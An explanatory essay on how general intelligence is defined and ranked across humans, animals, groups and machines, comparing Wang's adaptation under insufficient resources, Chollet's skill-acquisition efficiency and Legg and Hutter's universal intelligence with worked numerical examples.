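# General Intelligence as Adaptation with Limited Resources, and How It Ranks Humans, Animals, Groups and Machines

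## What is being defined, and what a ranking requires

General intelligence is competence, or the ability to gain it, across many kinds of goals and surroundings. The idea comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman noticed early in the twentieth century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor explained the pattern. AI researchers later applied the term to machines, and some of them want a definition that also covers animals, insect colonies and anything else that pursues goals. They have not agreed on a definition. Some measure what a system can already do, and others measure how well it learns. They also disagree about whether a system should score lower for using more time, memory or data, and whether humans are the right standard of comparison.

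Whether a chess program, a rat or a child ranks as the most intelligent depends on what the ranking measures. The program beats every human at chess but can do nothing in a maze. The rat will find the food in an unfamiliar maze after some wandering, and where the route follows a scent it may well learn faster than the child would. The child loses to the program at chess and spends the first week at a new school getting lost, but by the end of term will have learned the building, a timetable, forty names and several playground games. Ranking by peak performance puts the program first. Ranking by the range of things learned favours the child, although the rat can also win if the tasks are the ones rats face.

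A *system* is whatever one wants to rank, such as the program, the rat, the child, or an ant colony taken as a whole. Its *goal* is the result that counts as success, such as checkmate. Its *environment* is whatever it acts on and receives observations from, including whatever decides whether it has succeeded. The rat's environment includes the walls, the smells and the experimenter who puts out the food. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a developer who judges whether an AI has served its purpose is part of that AI's environment.

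*Skill* is how well a system does a particular task at a given moment, such as how well a chess program plays today. *Adaptation* is a change in behaviour that draws on the system's own past experience and serves its goals, as when a rat stops entering an arm of a maze that it has twice found empty. A programmer who installs a better version of the chess program raises its skill, but the program has not adapted. *Priors* are the knowledge or structure a system has before it meets a task, such as the opening moves that programmers store in a chess program. *Resources* are the time, computation, memory, energy, data or actions a system uses in pursuing a goal, such as the electricity a chess program uses to choose each move.

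### Doing a task and learning to do it

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses a guessing game to separate skill from adaptation. In each round someone tosses two coins, and the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so a player that always guesses "one" has the best possible strategy without learning anything. A player that keeps count of the heads would score about the same. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81 per cent of rounds and one head in 18 per cent. The fixed player's success rate drops from 50 to 18 per cent and stays there, while the player that keeps count notices the bias, switches to guessing "two" and rises to 81 per cent.

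Skill at chess can mislead in the same way. Nobody is born knowing the game, as Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, so a strong human player must have learned it through abilities that would have served for much else. Chess skill is therefore good evidence of a general ability to learn in a human, but not in a machine, because developers can supply the skill directly through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened.

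It does not follow that only learning counts. A young child learns quickly but makes mistakes that any adult would avoid, and people disagree about which of the two is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter trace the disagreement to time scale. Success at the first attempt may reflect only experience, while success in the very long run may require little more than trying everything. They compare two agents (their word for systems that act). One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points in every round. The other explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2 points, and then earns 1.0 in every round. The first leads by 90 points to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second catches up at round 640 and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Neither agent changes at round 640, so a ranking by total score has to specify a time horizon.

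Most standard intelligence tests are static, meaning that the test-taker solves one-off problems and nobody observes whether feedback would have helped. In a dynamic test, the examiner responds to each attempt, and the test-taker has to adjust before the next. Dynamic tests come closer to measuring adaptation, but they cost more to run and give the examiner more room to influence the result, so psychologists have been slow to adopt them.

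### Why an IQ score does not settle the matter

An IQ test may still look like the obvious way to decide who is more intelligent. The trouble lies in what the number means. Alfred Binet's test of 1905 consisted of 30 short tasks, and he compared each child's result with those of children of the same age. The first "intelligence quotient" divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Psychologists have since dropped mental age, which never made sense for adults. They now fit the scores of a reference group to a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15:

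IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

IQ measures how a person performs relative to a reference group. Someone who solves 40 puzzles out of 60 has an IQ of 100 if the group averages 40, but 115 if the group averages 30 with a standard deviation of 10. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026), average scores have risen by about 5 to 25 points per generation, so test makers have to keep recalculating the scale.

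A chess program has no such group. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) objects that it is unclear which machines one would average over, and Legg and Hutter add that machines can differ in performance by many orders of magnitude while new technology keeps changing the distribution. Ant colonies, infants and cats cannot take the test at all. Chen warns against treating this as a low score, because a person who cannot communicate with the examiner may be more intelligent than one who can but does badly.

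A machine's score on a human intelligence test doesn't support the conclusion usually drawn from a person's score. The computer scientist Pei Wang explains why in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. People start life with fairly similar problem-solving abilities, so an adult who solves more puzzles has probably learned better. Puzzles therefore test learning indirectly in humans. A computer may solve them because its designer had the test in mind, and may be unable to learn anything else. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of under 1,000 lines that did relatively well on many IQ tests, though they insisted it was not intelligent. *AI Evaluation* (2014) uses their program as an argument against giving machines human tests.

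### How to choose among definitions

A better test would first require deciding what to measure. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathered some 70 definitions. The psychologist Edwin Boring identified intelligence with whatever intelligence tests measure. The World Book Encyclopedia defines it as "the ability to adapt to the environment", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Three features recur across the collection: a system that interacts with an environment, success at some goal, and adaptation to different goals and environments. Limited resources appear mostly in the definitions from AI researchers. Wang gives the plausible explanation that psychologists wanted to tell people apart, so they had no reason to mention the shortage of knowledge and time that every human mind works under.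 Computer scientists cannot take that shortage for granted when they define intelligence.

Wang also distinguishes two kinds of definition. A dictionary definition describes how people already use a word. A working definition, which a researcher may propose alone, sets out how people should use the word for some purpose. According to Wang, the dictionary definition of AI is what AI researchers have been doing. That helps a journal editor decide whether a paper is in scope, but it gives a research project no direction.

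Showing that people use a word differently is not enough to refute a working definition, but some working definitions are better than others. Wang compares them using four tests from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set them out in 1950 while trying to define probability precisely. Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept by a more exact one *explication*.

The first test is similarity to existing usage. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres, which fails this test. Wang sets rough limits by requiring that the definition apply to an ordinary human, leave room for non-human cases, and exclude a program that merely sorts lists. A good definition can overrule usage within such limits. Zoologists stopped classifying whales as fish, and astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" in 2006 that excluded Pluto and kept the other eight. The Internet Encyclopedia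 of Philosophy's *Explication* treats the planet case as a largely unproblematic success.

The next criterion, exactness, rules out definitions that rely on words such as "mind" or "thinking", which are no clearer than "intelligence". Chen adds that comparisons between people and machines have their own problem, because a term like "memory" can seem exact but mean different things for each. One can add more memory to a computer, for example.

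For Carnap, a definition was fruitful if it was useful for stating general laws. He knew of psychological quantities with exact test procedures that researchers abandoned because the numbers weren't connected to anything else. Wang instead treats fruitfulness as guidance for research. A fruitful definition helps a builder decide which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to leave out. As a result, someone who wants to measure systems and someone who wants to build one can apply the same four tests to the same definition and reach opposite verdicts. Simplicity, the last test, is mostly used to choose between definitions that do equally well on the other three.

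The tests can also conflict. Chen notes that speed at solving a thousand equations would be an exact and simple measure, but far from what anyone means by intelligence. Wang concedes that each researcher decides subjectively how much weight each test gets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* interprets Carnap as holding that no explication is the correct one and that several can coexist for different purposes.

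The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that to replace an everyday concept with an exact one is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many of the original problems came from vague language. Both have a point here. Distinguishing what the chess program can do from what it can learn resolves much of the puzzle about it, but no exact definition can settle which of the two matters.

### Total and partial orders

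Carnap distinguished concepts that classify things ("warm"), concepts that compare them ("warmer") and concepts that assign them numbers ("25 degrees"). A ranking needs at least the comparative kind. A definition gives a *total order* if it lets us compare any two systems, as a single score always does, and a *partial order* if it lets us compare only some pairs. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* gives a partial order, in which one system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and some more.

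The hypothetical scores below, from 0 to 1, show how well each system does after an hour of practice. Each of the last three columns gives a weighted average of these scores. Where one task counts for 80 per cent, the other two count for 10 per cent each.

| System | Chess | Scent maze | New playground game | Equal weights | Chess 80% | Maze 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
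| Rat | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Child | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

Each system comes first under a different set of weights, even with the same scores. None of the three scores at least as high as another on every task, so a partial order leaves them all unranked. It would still place this rat above a slower one that scored 0.7 in the maze and zero on the other tasks, and no choice of positive weights could reverse that. A partial order keeps only the comparisons that do not depend on the weights, so it often cannot rank the pairs people most want to compare.

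The main definitions differ on these points. They include those of Wang, Legg and Hutter, and Chollet, as well as two recent measures that use people as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments and compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed on their first run.

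| Definition | What it measures | Do resources count? | Are humans the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources (Wang) | Capacity to adapt when knowledge and resources fall short | Yes, scarcity is part of the definition | No |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Expected success over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones | No | No |
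| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | New skill gained for the priors and experience used | Yes, priors and experience | Yes, for the range of tasks |
| Task inclusion (*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*) | Whether one system completes all of another's tasks and more | Not in the comparison itself | No |
| Action efficiency (*ARC-AGI-3*) | How few moves a system needs in an unfamiliar environment | Yes, actions | Yes, for the baseline |
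| Parity with an educated adult (*A Definition of AGI*) | Breadth and depth of human cognitive abilities | Not as a general cost | Yes |

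## Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". He has used this definition since 1995 and argued for it at length in 2019.

The idea grew out of a contrast between programs and minds. A programmer normally designs a program to do something in one correct way, while a mind does its best with whatever it has. In computer science, solving a problem by computation, in the strict sense, means stating it as a mapping from inputs to outputs, finding an algorithm (a finite, repeatable procedure) that carries out the mapping, and running the algorithm on a computer. This fails if nobody can state the problem so precisely, if the system has no algorithm for it, or if the algorithm needs more time or memory than the system has. For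 example, nobody can state the problem of choosing a career that precisely. A program could in principle play perfect chess by working through every possible game, but no computer could finish. People deal with such problems all the time, though imperfectly, and Wang defines intelligence as the ability to do so.

Wang thinks other definitions of intelligence are based on the wrong feature of the human mind. Requiring a brain-like structure is like requiring an aircraft to fly like a bird. Requiring human-like behaviour, as people do when they treat the Turing test as a definition, would rule out an intelligent alien. (Alan Turing proposed that a machine counts as thinking if its conversation passes for a person's, but he never said that a thinking machine must pass.) If intelligence means solving problems that only people can solve, each problem stops counting once a computer solves it, and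 AI becomes "whatever hasn't been done yet". Lists of cognitive functions, such as planning and perception, have split the field into specialities whose results are hard to combine. Wang looks for one principle behind all the functions, but concedes that most people will doubt there is one until somebody builds a convincing system based on it.

### Finite, real-time and open

Whether knowledge and resources are sufficient depends on the problems a system faces. It has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves it perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory the procedure needs. Wang divides the shortage into three conditions, all of which apply to a doctor working alone on a night shift in an emergency ward.

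The doctor is *finite*. A finite system's speed and memory stay roughly constant over any given period. Every physical system is finite, but many theoretical models leave this limit out. A system that accounts for its limits has to manage its resources, as the doctor does when deciding who can wait.

The doctor also works in *real time*. New tasks can arrive at any moment, even while the doctor is busy, and each has some time pressure, even if it is only "as soon as possible". An answer loses value over time, so a correct diagnosis may be worth nothing if it comes too late.

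Finally, the doctor's work is *open*, meaning that a task can be about anything, as long as it reaches the system in a form the system can take in. The doctor has to respond sensibly even when a patient has symptoms the doctor has never seen, or when a test result contradicts what the doctor believed an hour ago.

These conditions describe a system's overall situation and need not hold for every task. The doctor, for example, knows exactly how to treat a clean cut. Wang argues that even when a system solves a problem, it may have started without enough knowledge to do so, because it could not have counted on a ready-made procedure.

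Under these conditions no answer is guaranteed to be correct or optimal, but some ways of coping are still better than others. Wang's own AI project, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), shows what he has in mind. As *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (2018) explains, NARS attaches two numbers to each belief:

frequency = positive evidence / all evidence so far

confidence = all evidence so far / (all evidence so far + a constant)

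If the constant is 1 and NARS has a record of only one bird, which flew, "birds fly" has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5. After ten birds, nine of which flew, the frequency is 0.9 and the confidence is 10/11, or about 0.91. Confidence approaches 1 but never reaches it, so any belief about the world can be revised. Because NARS cannot process everything it has stored, it also gives its tasks, beliefs and concepts priorities, and selects what to work on at random with a bias towards high priorities. Wang says that attention and forgetting both result from this rationing, without separate mechanisms.

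### Why "insufficient" is stricter than "bounded"

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, argued in the 1950s that people cannot weigh every option and every consequence before they act. He called sensible choice within these limits *bounded rationality*. Wang acknowledges Simon's influence but points out that bounded resources may still be enough. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display is bounded, yet it has all the knowledge and memory it needs for the sums it accepts, and it rejects longer ones. A system that meets Wang's conditions must be open, so it can't accept only the tasks it already knows how to do. He adds that Simon's programs, such as the General Problem Solver, used rules of thumb to avoid exhaustive search but did not work in real time or learn better rules.

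The computer scientist Stuart Russell went further with *bounded optimality*, the capacity to behave as successfully as possible given the available information and computing power. Suppose a machine must answer within one second. Program A gives perfect answers but takes ten seconds, while programs B and C answer within a second and score 80 and 60. B is boundedly optimal because it scores highest within the time limit. Wang objects that this assumes a given set of programs to choose from. NARS must assemble a method from smaller parts for each problem, under time pressure that can change while it works. It never repeats the process exactly, so the usual mathematical analysis of an algorithm's running time does not apply.

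Wang's conditions are closer to the doctor's situation, but Russell's definition, unlike Wang's, specifies exactly what the best possible system would be. Legg and Hutter leave resource limits out of their definition, whereas Wang and Russell both include them.

### What counts as adapting

Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to predict the future and dividing limited resources among unlimited demands.

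One is that adaptation depends on the attempt, not the outcome. In the earlier coin game, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, notices that the coins are biased towards heads, and switches its guess from "one" to "two". If someone then swaps in fair coins, "two" wins only 25 per cent of the rounds, while a player that kept guessing "one" wins 50 per cent. The switch was still adaptive, because past experience supported it. No system can guarantee that the future will resemble the past, so judging adaptation by results would partly reward luck.

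This clause needs a standard for judging whether experience supports a change in behaviour. A player that responds to a run of double heads by guessing "none" has also changed its behaviour because of its experience, but nobody would want to call that intelligent. The definition gives no such standard for systems in general, though the rules of NARS provide one for NARS.

The other clause limits intelligence to changes within the lifetime of a single system. In evolution, changes arise regardless of what the organisms have experienced, and which changes survive depends on later events. Wang therefore excludes the evolution of a species but includes learning by its members.

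Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, thought the word "adaptation" was too loose, since one could say that sand adapts to the shape of a bucket. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, called Wang's definition the most important so far and proposed adding "discretionarily constrained" to it. An intelligent system should be able to work under whatever restrictions it or someone else chooses, such as doing the dishes before noon or without breaking any. Evolution can't follow such restrictions. Wang's definition already excludes evolution by requiring that changes depend on experience, so the addition matters mainly for what else it requires. Thórisson also expects any generally intelligent agent to be able to explain what it does and why. Adding that to the definition would exclude many animals that learn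 well.

Wang's account implies that the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, however great, which is called instinct in animals and computation in computers. *Intelligence defined*, a section of Wang's online book, describes an instinctive system as one that always gives the same problem the same solution. Wang says that instinct is usually simpler and more efficient when surroundings hardly change, and that neither instinct nor intelligence works when they are completely unpredictable. Intelligence has the advantage when surroundings change, but not too fast or too radically.

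William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, doubted that intelligence and computation are so different. AI researchers have long used heuristics, and *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Rapaport, 2020) defines a heuristic as an algorithm for a different problem whose solution is good enough for the original one. A program can therefore give imperfect answers and still be computing in the ordinary sense. Wang agrees that each step in NARS follows an algorithm, but argues that the path through the steps depends on memory, which every task changes, so the system may handle the same question differently later.

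Rapaport is right that this does not take NARS outside computation. If we treat everything that has ever happened to NARS as one long input, the same input will produce the same behaviour, apart from its random choices. Wang's own formal sketch describes an intelligent system as a function from its whole experience to its whole behaviour. Systems still differ in whether their answer to a problem depends on their past experience, and that difference is enough for ranking them.

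### Skill and its rate of change

Suppose we can measure how well a system solves problems at time *t*, and call the score S(t). Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, identifies S(t) with skill and its rate of change, S′(t), with intelligence. Over an interval, the average rate is

(later score − earlier score) / time elapsed

and S′(t) is what this approaches as the interval shrinks.

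The table gives hypothetical scores out of 100 on an arithmetic test over ten sessions. The calculator's ability is fixed. The classifier is a program that learns from examples to match sums with answers. It gains 10 points a session until its developers stop training it after session seven. The learner gains 3 points every session.

| System | Start | After 2 | After 4 | After 6 | After 8 | After 10 | Final rate per session |
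|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Classifier | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Learner | 10 | 16 | 22 | 28 | 34 | 40 | 3 |

After ten sessions, the calculator has the most skill, followed by the classifier and then the learner. The learner ranks first by final rate of change, with the other two tied at zero. If the classifier were still improving by a tenth of a point per session, this order would be the exact reverse of the skill ranking. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, which Wang wrote with colleagues, places most machine learning systems in the same middle position, above conventional programs but below systems that go on learning, because they keep approaching a ceiling. Any of the three may have the most skill at a given moment.

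The case for using the rate is that we can't tell from a machine's score alone how the machine reached it. The calculator's 95 came from its designers. Wang argues that because people start from similar levels, even IQ measures learning more than it seems to. His argument best fits the original IQ, the quotient of mental age to real age, but it also has some force for modern scores, which compare people of the same age.

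But a ranking by rate depends on when the rate is measured. In the first seven sessions the classifier learns more than three times as fast as the learner, and over all ten it averages 7 points a session, compared with the learner's 3. The classifier ranks lower only because the comparison is made after training has stopped.

The test also affects the measured rate of learning. At its present pace, the learner would overtake the classifier in session 27 and the calculator in session 29. After session 30 it would have full marks, and its rate would drop to zero even if it could still learn as well as ever. S(t) therefore has to cover an open-ended supply of tasks. Even then, the ranking by learning can depend on the scale. Someone who goes from 10 to 40 gains 30 points, while someone who goes from 80 to 95 gains only 15. But the first person has cut mistakes by a third, from 90 to 60, and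 the second has cut them by three quarters, from 20 to 5, so the second ranks higher if learning is measured by the proportional drop in mistakes. The second person has more skill on either scale.

S′(t) also conflicts somewhat with the rule that adaptation is a matter of the attempt. The coin player's score falls after the swap, so S′(t) is negative just when, by Wang's account, the player has adapted. The rate can only be evidence of intelligence, and it is good evidence only when conditions are fairly stable. Wang accepts something close to this, since he holds that tests should track change over time and use varied tasks, and that each test adds evidence without settling the matter.

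### Which systems qualify, and how they compare

Wang's definition includes animals without modification. *Types of intelligence*, another section of his online book, notes that researchers who study animal behaviour already separate instinct, which a species inherits, from intelligence, which depends on an individual's experience. A dog that learns to expect food at the sound of a bell is building simple causal knowledge. Groups qualify if their behaviour changes with their experience as a group, so the definition alone doesn't settle whether an ant colony or a company is intelligent. We would recognise an intelligent alien by its ability to adapt to a new environment, since it might not behave like us or be good at the same things. An ordinary sorting program doesn't qualify at any level, however fast it runs.

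Psychologists' descriptions of the human mind give the definition some support. Jean Piaget called intelligence "the most highly developed form of mental adaptation". A 1992 textbook by Medin and Ross describes much intelligent behaviour as a way of coping with too little information and too many possibilities.

Among the systems that qualify, intelligence comes in degrees. According to *Intelligence defined*, one system is more intelligent than another if, everything else being equal, it adapts faster, accepts more forms of input or uses its resources more efficiently. This is only a partial order, because it doesn't rank two systems if one adapts faster and the other accepts more forms of input. The book also defines a relative score: if a system is more intelligent than *m* of the *n* systems comparable with it, its degree of intelligence is *m/n*. A system more intelligent than six of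 eight comparable systems scores 0.75. If engineers then built four more comparable systems, all more intelligent than it, its score would drop to 0.5 even though the system itself had not changed.

When Wang compares versions of NARS, he counts a richer internal language, more inference rules or more senses as gains in intelligence, and improvements from training only as gains in skill. A design change that helps with some tasks and hurts with others may give a version a different "personality" at roughly the same level of intelligence. He considers it meaningless to compare NARS with AI systems that pursue a very different idea of intelligence, except on skill at a specific application. Comparing it with a human or an animal makes more sense to him, because they too adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang's definition may therefore not allow the comparison most people want,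 between a person and the leading AI of the day.

*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* uses a related definition that makes systems easier to compare, based on how fast a system adapts and how much energy it uses to adapt. Wang requires only that resources be insufficient, whereas this definition also counts how much of them a system uses.

Wang also rejects *superintelligence*, if the word means a higher kind of intelligence than ours. He thinks it possible, or even inevitable, that machines will surpass people in the range of problems they solve. But if intelligence is a principle, a machine that follows it may be far more capable than a person without having a new kind of intelligence, and people would still understand in general how it worked. Wang calls a mind that worked on a principle beyond all human comprehension an "artificial god", and he sees no use in discussing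 what by definition nobody could understand. In terms of the curves, a superintelligence would be a system whose rate of learning kept rising. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* found no convincing evidence in 2018 that anyone could build one, and suggested that intelligence has an upper limit not much above the human level.

Nothing in the definition implies such a limit. By Wang's rule for comparisons, a machine that adapted a thousand times as fast as a person would be more intelligent, everything else being equal. It might use no new principle, but that would matter little to people who had to deal with it. Knowing the principle might not help them much either, because, according to the same paper, knowing the design of NARS is not enough to predict accurately how it will process a task. Wang has a good argument that "a higher kind of intelligence" is an unclear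 phrase, but his case against machines that are much more intelligent in degree is only a conjecture.

### How much success should count

Wang's definition does not count the calculator's being right 95 per cent of the time as intelligence, and some critics think this goes too far. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) accept that intelligence is more than completing tasks. A nematode worm thrives because its goals are simple and its surroundings stable, a strategy they call the "Resilient Idiot". But they think Wang's definition risks leaving out two kinds of system that people call intelligent.

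A "Resilient Expert" knows so much, and has so many backup methods, that it rarely runs short of knowledge or resources. Crosby and Shevlin's example is the honeybee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun's position, polarised light on overcast days, and by tracking its own movements. A "Fragile Genius" does something extraordinary but copes badly when it lacks knowledge or resources, like a composer of dazzling symphonies who cannot reliably get fed or dressed. Crosby and Shevlin add that most of us are Fragile Geniuses, since few people could find food or build a shelter without the culture and technology around them.

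The word "capacity" provides part of the answer, because a system that has no need to adapt today may still be able to. Rapaport reports Daniel Schlegel's remark that, without this word, an action would stop being intelligent as soon as someone understood it well enough not to need adaptation. A Resilient Expert therefore counts as intelligent if it could still learn when its world changed. If it could not, Wang would call it skilled rather than intelligent. Many of the bee's abilities are inherited and would count as instinct, but learning landmarks during its life would count towards its intelligence. The composer is harder to place, because Wang can credit the learning behind the symphonies, but people ordinarily give credit for the symphonies as well.

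Crosby and Shevlin ask only for a slightly larger role for success and propose no formula. The ten-session example can illustrate the effect with a weighted average of skill, as a share of 100, and the final rate, as a share of the learner's 3 points. With equal weights, the learner scores 0.70 and the calculator 0.48. The calculator scores higher only when skill receives more than about 65 per cent of the weight. Giving success slightly more weight would therefore leave the learner first in this example, but it would separate the calculator and the classifier, which tied on rate alone.

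*What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) brings success back into the definition in another way. It defines intelligence as the capability to adapt to an environment with *limited* computational resources, and general intelligence as the same capability in an *open* environment, which can change fundamentally and whose possible problems nobody has listed. Xu wanted a minimal definition that researchers could agree on, and chose "limited" as a weaker condition than Wang's "insufficient" so that ordinary machine learning would count as intelligent. However, it counts only during training. The classifier in the example would be intelligent during its seven sessions but not afterwards. A language model would also stop being intelligent once its training ended, unless what it learns during a conversation counts. A brute-force search program never qualifies, however hard the problems it solves.

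Xu considers his definition of general intelligence almost equivalent to Wang's definition of intelligence, because limited resources in an open environment are bound to run short. He puts disputed requirements, such as working in real time, into a separate set of "principles" that different schools can fill in as they like. This makes the definition easier to agree on because it leaves much of the disagreement unresolved.

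Xu's definition of adaptation differs from Wang's more than he suggests, because it requires performance to tend to improve while the environment is relatively stable. This requirement handles the coin players better than Wang's rule does. The player that switched to "two" improved for as long as the coins stayed biased, and the later swap doesn't count against it. The player that switched to "none" never improved, so it did not adapt.

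Chollet's definition also puts learning above skill, and Wang sees some overlap with his own. But Wang objects to ARC, the visual puzzles Chollet designed to test intelligence, because a test that relies entirely on vision is too specific for a system like NARS. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) combines the two views. Like Chollet's definition, it requires an intelligent agent to cope with "unknown unknowns", but it uses "adapt" in a sense closer to Wang's.

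Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, does not object to Wang's definition as one among several. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Stone (2020) prefers a "big tent" in which researchers work from different definitions, or from none, and he objects to using a narrow one to decide what counts as AI. This does little to weaken Wang's position, because Wang accepts that other definitions have their uses and mainly wants researchers to say which one they are using.

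Stone's other, more serious criticism is that the definition does not stand alone. He says it fails the test of exactness because readers need two and a half pages of explanation to find out what "adapt" and "insufficient" mean. Nobody could work out from Wang's one sentence that evolution is excluded or that an adjustment that makes things worse can still be intelligent. Both points affect which systems qualify, so anyone ranking systems by Wang's definition has to use the longer account.

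## Success across all environments

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which makes success central to intelligence, whereas Wang gives it almost no role. Like Wang, they do not take humans as the standard, but they go further than he does by turning their definition into a formula. It gives every agent a single score, called *universal intelligence*, and so ranks all agents in a total order. Adaptation matters only as a means to a high score. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, and a move that succeeds in one may fail in another, so an agent can do well across many of them only by learning from what happens.

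### The formula

The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they cannot assume that every agent understands instructions. Animal researchers use food for the same reason. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns a reward varies, so the environment effectively sets the task. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

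Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum (Σ) runs over all computable environments μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of that environment in bits.

An environment is computable if a computer could simulate it, given enough time. Coin tossing is computable because a computer can work out the odds, even though it cannot predict the result. Legg and Hutter wanted the widest class of environments they could defend. They excluded environments that no computer can simulate because nobody could use them as tests, and most would have no pattern for an agent to learn. They know of no evidence that the physical world is not computable.

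The expected reward V is an average because both the agent and the environment may behave randomly. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward from each environment at 1. This removes the need to choose a time horizon, which decided the earlier comparison between a quick agent and an exploring one. Each environment instead has its own schedule of rewards, and an agent that explores for too long may miss most of them.

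There are infinitely many computable environments, so the formula cannot give them all equal weight. The no-free-lunch theorem, which weights all problems equally, therefore does not apply. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth, which an examiner would mark wrong.

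They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long string of random digits usually has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one with 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.

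A complex environment can still be easy, because it can give the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because they want to favor agents that prefer simple explanations of their surroundings, and those explanations have to cover the whole environment, not only the part that earns rewards.

Averaging over environments also reduces the role of luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be saying yes every time, but this stranger shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Wang would judge the attempt here instead of the outcome. Legg and Hutter judge outcomes, but they do so across all environments and give more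 weight to the simpler ones in which saying yes keeps winning money. This partly answers an objection from Chen, who points out that we can't tell from a good result whether the agent foresaw it.

### From random moves to AIXI

Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank some imaginary agents and one real one, Deep Blue. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, apart from agents that try to fail. It collects some reward, because some environments reward any action, but it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. Deep Blue also scores very low. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess has a tiny weight because it is a complex environment, and Deep Blue can do nothing elsewhere.

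A very simple learner beats both. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the highest average for the current observation, and otherwise it picks at random. Almost every environment has some regularity that such a table can capture.

The table learner still misses simple patterns. Suppose an environment gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The best strategy is to alternate between two actions, but the table learner cannot connect its present action with its last one, as a learner whose table covers the last two rounds can.

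Neither the simple learner nor the one with more memory plans ahead. Legg and Hutter imagine a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down on the next turn gives a larger one. Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times as much reward as resting for both turns. A learner that looks only one reward ahead stays at the bottom, except when it occasionally climbs at random, while one that looks two rewards ahead climbs on purpose. Legg and Hutter therefore rank the learner with more memory above the simple one, and the learner that also looks ahead above both. They add that for more complex agents it is usually hard to work out which would score higher.

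AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks first because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from the theory of AIXI. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. AIXI does best on average, but other agents can do better in particular environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of roads, although Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI at anything other than driving.

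Legg and Hutter do not say where humans rank. A person should do well in very simple environments, but it is hard to know how people would do in more complex ones, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, and that only experiments could settle the question.

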